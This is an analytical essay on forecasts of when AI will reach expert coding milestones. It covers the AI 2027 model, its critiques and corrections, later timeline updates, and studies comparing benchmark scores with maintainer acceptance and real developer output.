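AI's help with research shortens the times between milestones. In the model, half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and AI's help speeds up only the algorithmic half. If a superhuman coder makes algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, as Lifland assumes, overall progress is 4.75 times as fast. The speed-up starts at about 1.1 and grows as AI approaches the target, so calendar intervals shrink even in the case labelled exponential.

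The forecast then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than the public can use. The calculation was repeated thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs. With Lifland's inputs, half of the runs reached a superhuman coder by August 2027, and the 80% range was October 2025 to 2039.

Lifland gave more weight to a second method. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, and adds time for each remaining difference from real work. For example, Lifland added six months for learning to work without ready-made tests and three months for handling large codebases. This method gave a median of December 2028. Lifland's overall forecast, which allowed for factors outside both methods, was 2030, and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional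 forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a combined median of 2033.

### What titotal found

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued that the shape of the accelerating curve had weak support and largely determined the result. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The target also matters much less under this acceleration. Raising the target from 250 to 20,000 hours adds only 8 months, compared with 28 if every doubling takes 4.5 months.

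A Reddit user tested this by running the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, about 36 doublings lower. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. Despite its influence, the 10% shrinkage was a fixed number in the original model, with no uncertainty range.

titotal also fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's results. Each had three adjustable numbers, and they matched the data about equally well. On one, where each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite by 2030. On the other, it is only a few months by then.

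To show how many curves a forecaster could choose from, titotal drew six, each defensible if the forecaster gave a plausible reason for ignoring some of the data.

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's target | Reaches Lifland's target |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 model, accelerating case | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady doublings at the 2024–25 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
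| Milder acceleration that never becomes infinite | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady doublings at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve with a 10-hour ceiling | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of them. The mid-2026 dates have already failed as forecasts of a superhuman coder, since the AI Futures Project was still forecasting an easier milestone in August 2026. That counts against those combinations of pace, shrinkage and target, but does not identify which part was wrong.

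Another criticism was that the model greatly overstated how much AI had already sped up AI research, which suggested that it also overstated the future speed-up. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2022 was only about 0.6 times as fast as in 2024. But Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress just 3–30% faster.

### The reply and the corrections

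The authors accepted this last criticism and traced it to a programming error. The code sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of 3.06 halfway to a superhuman coder, instead of the 1.87 Lifland had intended. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each.

They kept the accelerating curve. They conceded that their original explanation was underdeveloped and that the recent rise in METR's trend was weak evidence for it, but they still found the conceptual arguments persuasive and concluded that their 45% weight on acceleration had been too low. They responded to the complaint that the starting horizon made no difference by saying that the first doubling should take longer when the starting horizon is lower. They also defended publishing a rough model, arguing that the alternative was to rely on intuition alone.

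Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Changes that Lifland made in May 2025, prompted by Johnson, added the first 18 months of the delay, and fixing the error that titotal found added the other nine.

| Main corrections | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
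| Allow for diminishing returns to software research | 13 months later |
| Fix the growth of the research speed-up | 9 months later |
| Make shrinking intervals more likely at longer horizons | 5 months later |
| Add uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later |
| Add uncertainty about the size of the shrinkage | 1 month later |

The two corrections concerning AI's help with research moved the date by about 22 months, and the two concerning shrinkage moved it by about 6, though the effects overlap and so do not add up exactly. Critics had concentrated on the accelerating curve, but the mistakes that affected the date most were in the feedback from AI to AI research.

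### The doubling difficulty growth factor

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduces an easier milestone, the Automated Coder. A company has one when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

With every input at its median, the new model gave December 2031 for the original milestone, the superhuman coder. The old model had given January 2027 on an accelerating path and September 2028 on an exponential one. A smaller research speed-up before the milestone accounted for about two years of the five-year difference from the accelerating path. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and treating computing power for experiments as a limit on research added about another. Changes to other inputs, mostly those that govern the horizon trend, added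 the last year. The authors say these improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did.

The new model expresses Lifland's 8% reduction in the effective compute needed for each successive doubling as a "doubling difficulty growth factor", d, of 0.92. If one doubling of the time horizon requires effective compute to grow by τ factors of ten, the next requires dτ and the one after that d²τ.

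This factor equals the interval ratio only if effective compute grows at a constant rate. Let g₁ be the growth rate during one doubling, in factors of ten per year, and g₂ the rate during the next. The two doublings take τ/g₁ and dτ/g₂ years, so

r = d × g₁/g₂

| d | Growth rate of effective compute | Interval ratio r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | Stays the same | 0.92 |
| 0.92 | Rises by 10% | 0.84 |
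| 0.92 | Falls by half | 1.84 |
| 1 | Rises by 10% | 0.91 |

Calendar intervals can therefore shrink even if difficulty stays the same, or lengthen even as each doubling gets easier. A forecaster can't work out d from a measured interval ratio without also knowing how fast effective compute was growing.

METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons warns that d alone can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on its value. A simplified calculation shows why d matters so much. Suppose effective compute grows steadily and the 80% horizon was one hour at the start of 2026. Kokotajlo's median estimates in December 2025 were that the next doubling would take 5.5 months and that an Automated Coder would need a horizon of three working years. On these assumptions, the target is about 12.5 doublings away.

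| d | Months to the target | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 26 | 2028 |
| 0.92 | 45 | 2029 |
| 1 | 69 | 2031 |
| 1.1 | 127 | 2036 |
| 1.2 | 244 | 2046 |

The gap is wider in the full model because growth in computing power and staff slows over time, so later doublings happen when growth is slower. Setting d to 1 while keeping Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034.

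A faster current pace can make up for most of that delay. Kokotajlo also tried d = 1 with a doubling time of about four months, roughly the pace since 2024, and got 2030. Two forecasters can therefore give dates within a year of each other while disagreeing about whether doublings are getting easier.

### How the published dates moved

The authors adjust the model's results for factors it leaves out. The table gives their median dates after those adjustments.

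| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely 2027 | Likely 2027 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because their milestones differ. A Superhuman AI Researcher can replace all of a company's human AI researchers, which is harder than replacing its programmers. The November row therefore represents a bigger change than the difference in dates alone.

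AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the move in April to faster progress in coding agents. METR had published its revised task suite and results for new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because he was impressed by Opus 4.6.

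In the simplified calculation above, with d at 0.92, Kokotajlo's two changes bring the date forward from 45 months away to 30. The shorter measured doubling time alone accounts for 12 of those 15 months, so it contributed more to the shift than the stronger assumption about shrinkage.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead began to use coding uplift and revenue alongside task length in their forecasts (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They preferred it to task length because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and because disagreement about shrinkage makes forecasts from task length vary widely.

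Their simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone around May 2028. This is close to April's estimate, even though it assumes a constant doubling time.

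The inputs are very uncertain, however. Anthropic's staff reported that their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Starting from an uplift of 4 and using the 3.5-month doubling time derived from the surveys would bring the date forward to mid-2027. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound, would push it back to spring 2030, even with a five-month doubling time.

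The revenue forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses an exponential curve fitted to the relation between AI capability and the leading company's sales, and a guess at what sales would be when an Automated Coder arrived. The paper acknowledges that sales also depend on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Kokotajlo found it reassuring that all three methods gave similar dates. Their agreement is modest support, because the same person chose the inputs for all three, though without calculating the results first.

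### The November update

The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* followed less than three months later. Its main evidence was METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). On METR's index of test results, Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15, which is 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

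The authors' estimate that AI's help makes progress 1.7 times as fast depends on the overall pace of progress. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, a pace of 1.1 implies a speed-up from AI of only 1.08, and a pace of 2.9 implies 2.5. Even Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the most aggressive among the authors, gave less than a 4% chance in August to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November.

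Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
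| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out further acceleration from automation, but two of them still give 2027. The fourth includes it and gives an earlier date, partly because its runs also start with AI that has better research judgement. The overall conclusion therefore depends more on the faster pace already measured than on the assumption that the pace will keep rising.

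The argument is weakest on what caused that faster pace. METR found that faster growth in training compute explained little of it, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers computing power for experiments a likely driver. If so, AI's share is smaller than 80%, and the model runs that the authors kept are too optimistic about feedback. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with them as new evidence appeared.

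Other forecasters also moved their dates. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Many of these forecasters were responding to the same study of one company, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

### The record so far

*AI 2027* is easier to score than most forecasts because it included numerical predictions. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the actual figure was 74.5%. That is 0.14 halvings of the error rate instead of the predicted 0.90. The best score had passed 85% by April 2026, about nine months late. Respondents to a separate survey were also too optimistic, predicting 88% by the end of 2025 when the result was 81%.

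Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that progress across all the measures they scored was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, with more data, they put it at 70–90%. The result depends on how they combine the measures. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation was well behind.

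The score for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR's 80% horizon had advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the forecast's best-known graph, which the authors had published and shared. That graph did not come from the model, as titotal had pointed out, and it contained an error that made near-term growth too fast.

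Most other forecasters underestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026, made at the start of the year, looked too low within weeks, when METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. But the low end of METR's range for that model was about the same as its estimate for Opus 4.5. The result was still a good reason to raise the forecast, but it was too imprecise to show reliably how quickly the last doubling had come.

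Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Todd's own figures, meant to describe a continuation of existing trends, were also too low. For example, they put the score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

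Kokotajlo's record is mixed. The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, but in December 2025 he thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow within a year or two, because of the limit on scaling up reinforcement learning. That forecast has another year to run, though most of the evidence since then is against it.

### Correct dates and shrinking intervals

A forecast can get the dates right even if its reasoning is wrong. The next table starts from the AI 2027 model's 15-minute horizon in March 2025 and leaves out AI's help with research.

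| Path | After 10 months | After 20 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doubling every 4.5 months | 70 minutes | 5.4 hours | 25 hours |
| 4.5 months at first, then 10% less each time | 78 minutes | 12 hours | 344 hours |
| A doubling every 3.6 months | 103 minutes | 11.8 hours | 81 hours |

The February 2026 score came after about ten months, when the first two paths differed by only 12%, far less than METR's error range for a single model, so being on pace then was no evidence that intervals were shrinking. After 20 months, the path with shrinking intervals is well ahead of the first path, but steady doublings every 3.6 months lead to almost the same horizon as shrinking intervals do. Those two paths separate clearly only later, and by September 2027 they differ by a factor of four.

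The same problem applies to forecasts that were too low. A forecast that assumed seven-month doublings would have been too low whether the doublings came steadily every four months or kept getting faster. Todd's review shows that most people underestimated the pace, but it does not test whether the pace keeps rising.

Kokotajlo recognised this in December 2025. The model assumed that doublings get easier, but Kokotajlo leaned against treating the faster trend since 2024 as confirmation of this. Other benchmarks had sped up too, including some that should not accelerate under that theory, and the growth of reinforcement learning could also explain the faster trend.

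METR's study of Anthropic bears more directly on shrinking intervals, because it compares two periods at the same company on the same index. A gain of 15 points takes 12 months at the earlier rate of 15 points a year and about 6 months at the later rate of 29, an interval ratio of roughly 0.5. METR's alternative assumptions give ratios from 0.34 to 0.91. The ratio shows a change in the pace of progress, but a single ratio can't show whether each doubling of the time horizon has become easier, because a one-time jump to a faster steady pace would have produced the same figure.

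## Whether an expert score means expert work

Forecasts of expert coding usually assume that when AI halves its error rate or doubles its time horizon on a benchmark, it makes similar progress towards doing the work employers want. In March 2026, METR tested part of this assumption by asking maintainers of open-source projects whether they would accept AI-written code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of it, even after METR adjusted for how often they reject human-written code.

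### What maintainers accept

Four maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written a patch, and asked them to accept it or request changes as they normally would. The main comparison counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. This seems fair, because a check of failing patches for 27 tasks found only one task where an acceptable fix had failed the tests.

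The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that their projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with acceptable patches for 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. If the maintainers recognised some of the human patches, the 68% is too high and the adjusted AI scores are too low.

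Some rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others only fell short of the project's standards. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case from the second group. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines directly. The output is the same for now as if every line had gone through the function, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place.

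METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems.

Acceptance in real projects is harder to interpret, partly because developers can often approve their own work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that projects accepted 41% of AI agents' fixes for slow code and 80% of human ones. The rates were 39% for agents and 35% for people when counting only fixes that someone other than the author merged into the project. Accepted fixes also did not always make the code faster. Of 30 that the researchers measured, 18 met their standard for a real speed gain, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

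### Whether acceptance improves more slowly

In METR's study, adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The standard error was 5.5 points, so chance could explain the gap. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the gap shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, acceptance improved faster than test scores. METR considers the evidence for a slower trend weak.

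METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

From the first model to the last, the horizon doubled about every four months when measured by the tests and every seven or eight months when measured by the maintainers' decisions. These rates are very uncertain because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length and the maintainers' figures rise and fall from one model to the next. METR trusts only the size of the gap between the two horizons, which is about sixfold for the latest model.

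*Are LLMs not getting better* argues that acceptance did not improve during 2025. The essay compares how well three simple trends predict each model's acceptance rate when fitted to the other four. A flat line did best, a single step up in late 2024 came second and a steady rise came last. But with only five data points, a flat line has an advantage because it has the fewest parameters to estimate. Commenters added that the sample mixed flagship and cheaper models and ended before Claude Opus 4.5, which many developers considered a clear improvement.

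Acceptance rates can also hide progress. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were less serious, because the code passed the tests and fell short only on quality.

Even if maintainers always accepted the same share of passing patches, milestones would be spaced differently in real work than on the benchmark. Suppose they accept half, and the test score rises from 50% to 75% to 87.5% over two years, halving the error rate each year. The share of all patches accepted rises from 25% to 37.5% to 43.8%. The rejection rate falls from 75% to 62.5% to 56.3%, or by 0.26 halvings in the first year and 0.15 in the second. Milestones that are evenly spaced on the benchmark get further apart in real work, just as faulty tasks make later intervals on a benchmark look longer.

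A stricter standard can also widen the gap between models. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) added larger tasks and tougher criteria to a benchmark that grades whether maintainers would accept a patch. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Grok 4.7 fell from 47.6% to 28.6%. Measured in halvings of the distance to a full score, the gap between them grew from 0.21 to 0.39. Cognition sells its own coding agent, but its model SWE-2 scored lower than both on the new version.

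### How benchmark tasks differ from jobs

Most benchmark tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be checked automatically. They also require no prior knowledge of the project, while an employee may have years of it. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR points out that automatic checking creates a bias that is hard to remove. Companies can train models on anything a program can grade, so to keep gradable tasks from overstating real ability, a benchmark designer has to make them more realistic than the companies' own training tasks.

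Most projects that last months also require collaboration, but METR's tasks are all self-contained, and none involves repeated exchanges with a person. It is therefore unclear from METR's data whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone.

The link between task length and difficulty may be weaker in paid work too. OpenAI found that the price of a job on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, did not predict whether a model would succeed, even though price should roughly reflect how many hours a job takes. METR does not explain the result in its note.

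Some newer benchmarks leave more for the AI to work out. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 requests for changes to large projects. The median request is 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines of code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3% with partial credit, and on 80 tasks no model earned full credit in all five of its attempts. But the slightly older Opus 5 had solved almost every task on the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. Pigott selected the tasks for their difficulty, so the low scores show that there is work current models find hard, but not how common it is.

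### Large tasks that AI can check for itself

On some software tasks, AI does far better than its METR horizon suggests. Redwood Research estimated in early 2026 that the 50% horizon was about 20 times longer on tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. It had expected a factor of about four, and considered a factor well above 100 plausible.

This is because AI can write tests for such a task and then keep changing the program until it passes. A poor decision does little harm because the tests reveal it and the AI tries again. Easy checking also helps during training, but Redwood thinks the AI's ability to check its own work matters more. Its reason is that tasks developers can grade but the AI cannot check while working are much closer in difficulty to tasks nobody can check easily than to tasks the AI can check itself.

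Redwood's analysis describes trials of the same system on different kinds of work. On two software projects that might take a person 3 to 30 years, the AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality. On an AI research task that depended on finding good ideas, it made a few days to just over a week of progress.

MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, provides more public evidence. Models must rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. It estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% on the benchmark. Opus 4.7 scored 56%, but The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports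 that every model still failed on the most complex programs.

The original programs are public, so models may remember some of the code. But they rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of remembering, and failed to rebuild others that they partly remembered. In a discussion titled *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a reply on METR's behalf called MirrorCode less representative than METR's existing tasks.

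### One model at several points between novice and expert

One model can therefore be well past an expert milestone in one kind of work but short of a novice milestone in another. The table applies rough ratios from Redwood and METR to a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite, which is about the original estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Kind of work | Ratio to METR's suite | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
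| Large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas | 20 | 240 hours |
| METR's suite | 1 | 12 hours |
| Random internal tasks at AI companies | 1/3 to 1/2 | 4 to 6 hours |
| Operating a computer by looking at the screen | 1/100 to 1/40 | 7 to 18 minutes |

If a one-hour horizon counts as novice and a horizon of 167 hours, a working month, counts as expert, this model is beyond expert in the first row and below novice in the last. The ratios come from different models and dates, and Redwood's are estimates based on experience, so the horizons only illustrate the spread. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon would take about two years to grow from the third row's value to the first row's.

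Such differences change the dates of milestones, but not the intervals between them if the ratios stay constant. If the horizon on company tasks is always 2.5 times shorter than on METR's suite, each milestone arrives 1.3 doublings later, or about six months. If the gap instead widens by 10% with every doubling on METR's suite, the horizon on company tasks doubles every 152 days rather than every 131.

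Redwood did not think the gap for company tasks was growing quickly in early 2026. Judging by later OpenAI figures that Naam cites, it may have grown since, though some of the tasks behind those figures may have been impossible. Redwood also found that AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its general ability to do tasks. Judgement matters most when instructions are vague, so the last milestones in ordinary jobs could take longer to reach even if the time between benchmark milestones stays the same.

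On easy-to-check tasks, the ratio seems to have moved the other way. Redwood believes progress there is already superexponential, because an AI that keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes can work for as long as a task requires. This may be the best example so far of shrinking intervals. But it relies on demonstrations and private trials, and nobody can calculate an interval ratio from it without a series of dated measurements.

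### Why 99% reliability is hard to measure

Redwood expected the 90% horizon on these same tasks to be hours or days at the end of 2026, when the 50% horizon might be years. Similarly, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI could reliably complete some programming tasks that take people about half an hour, while METR's 50% horizon for the best model at the time was over five hours.

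Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a task takes a person 10 hours, and the person redoes it whenever the AI fails. If checking takes 1 hour, the average human time falls to 6 hours. If checking takes 5 hours, the average is 10 hours and the AI saves no time. At 99% success, the averages would be 1.1 and 5.1 hours. METR's January note suggests that automation may only be worthwhile at success rates of 98% or more when an undetected mistake could have serious consequences.

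By that note's estimate, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks without a failure (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so a perfect result is good evidence that the true rate is above 99%. Thirty tasks are too few to show this, because a 99% system would pass them all 74% of the time and a 95% system 21% of the time.

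Covering every doubling in task length from 1 hour to 128 hours would require eight sets of 300 tasks, or 2,400 in total, compared with 228 in METR's whole suite. Timing one person on each of the 300 tasks that take 128 hours would take 38,400 hours, or about 19 working years. The tasks also have to be varied, because a uniform set could leave out the kind that the AI fails.

Measuring a 99% horizon requires that almost none of the tasks be faulty. If 2% of them reject every correct solution, no model can score above 98%, so every model's estimated 99% horizon is zero. Probably more than 2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty.

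Forecasters who need high reliability therefore have to extrapolate from lower success rates, and the date they forecast depends on the curve they choose. At 131 days per doubling, the 99% milestone comes 2.2 years after the 50% milestone if the chance of failure is constant throughout a task, and 3.7 years after if it falls as the task goes on at the rate Ord considers typical.

A forecast based on 50% success can give the right intervals for 99% success if the gap between the two stays the same. METR's 80% horizons are only limited evidence that it does, because they come from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizons and so aren't fully independent of them.

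### More code and more released software

Another way to compare benchmarks with real work is to measure what programmers produce with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling output within a year. By the tenth month, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many code changes as before. The study also compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, excluding shifts that affected everyone at once, and found a factor of about 1.5. The true effect probably lies between the two, because some of the company-wide rise may also have come from AI.

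The added work seems to have been real, since the median change grew from 35 to 61 lines and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. But the number of changes per reviewer doubled, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The gain was 44% in newer projects but 12% in those from before 2022, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Knowledge of a project's history should matter most in older code, but the newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference.

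In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
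| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Proposed changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

If a forecaster had chosen "output doubles" as a milestone, AI would have passed it easily for commits but would be far from it for releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages where people still do the work, such as reviewing code and managing a release. In their model, extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage, so even unlimited code would raise releases by only a limited amount. They also found more new apps in most of the app stores they studied, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not yet discovered them.

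The two studies found different effects from the release of better models. Demirer and colleagues saw commits by early Claude Code users rise sharply after the release of Opus 4.5. A study by He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users over non-users after any new model. Their estimate is imprecise because few developers at the company still worked without AI, and comparing users with non-users cannot detect improvements that reached everyone.

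Experiments would give clearer answers, but they have become harder to run. In early 2025, METR found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers by 19%. In a February 2026 progress report, METR concluded that newer models probably speed developers up. The raw results understated the gain because some developers declined to take part or kept certain work out of the study.

None of these studies measures how skilled the AI is on its own. Releases could grow only slightly even if the AI codes as well as an expert, if people take just as long to decide what to build and to review the result. A much weaker AI could still produce a large rise in code changes if its users choose suitable tasks and correct its mistakes. The same problem affects Epoch AI's study of 41 main contributors to OpenAI's Codex project. In spring 2026, 8% of their working days produced code that would have taken an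 engineer without AI more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats this as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

Tracking how often experienced reviewers accept an AI's work unchanged, on the same kinds of task each year, would be a more direct way to date expert milestones. METR's maintainer study provides such a record for five models, the latest from September 2025.
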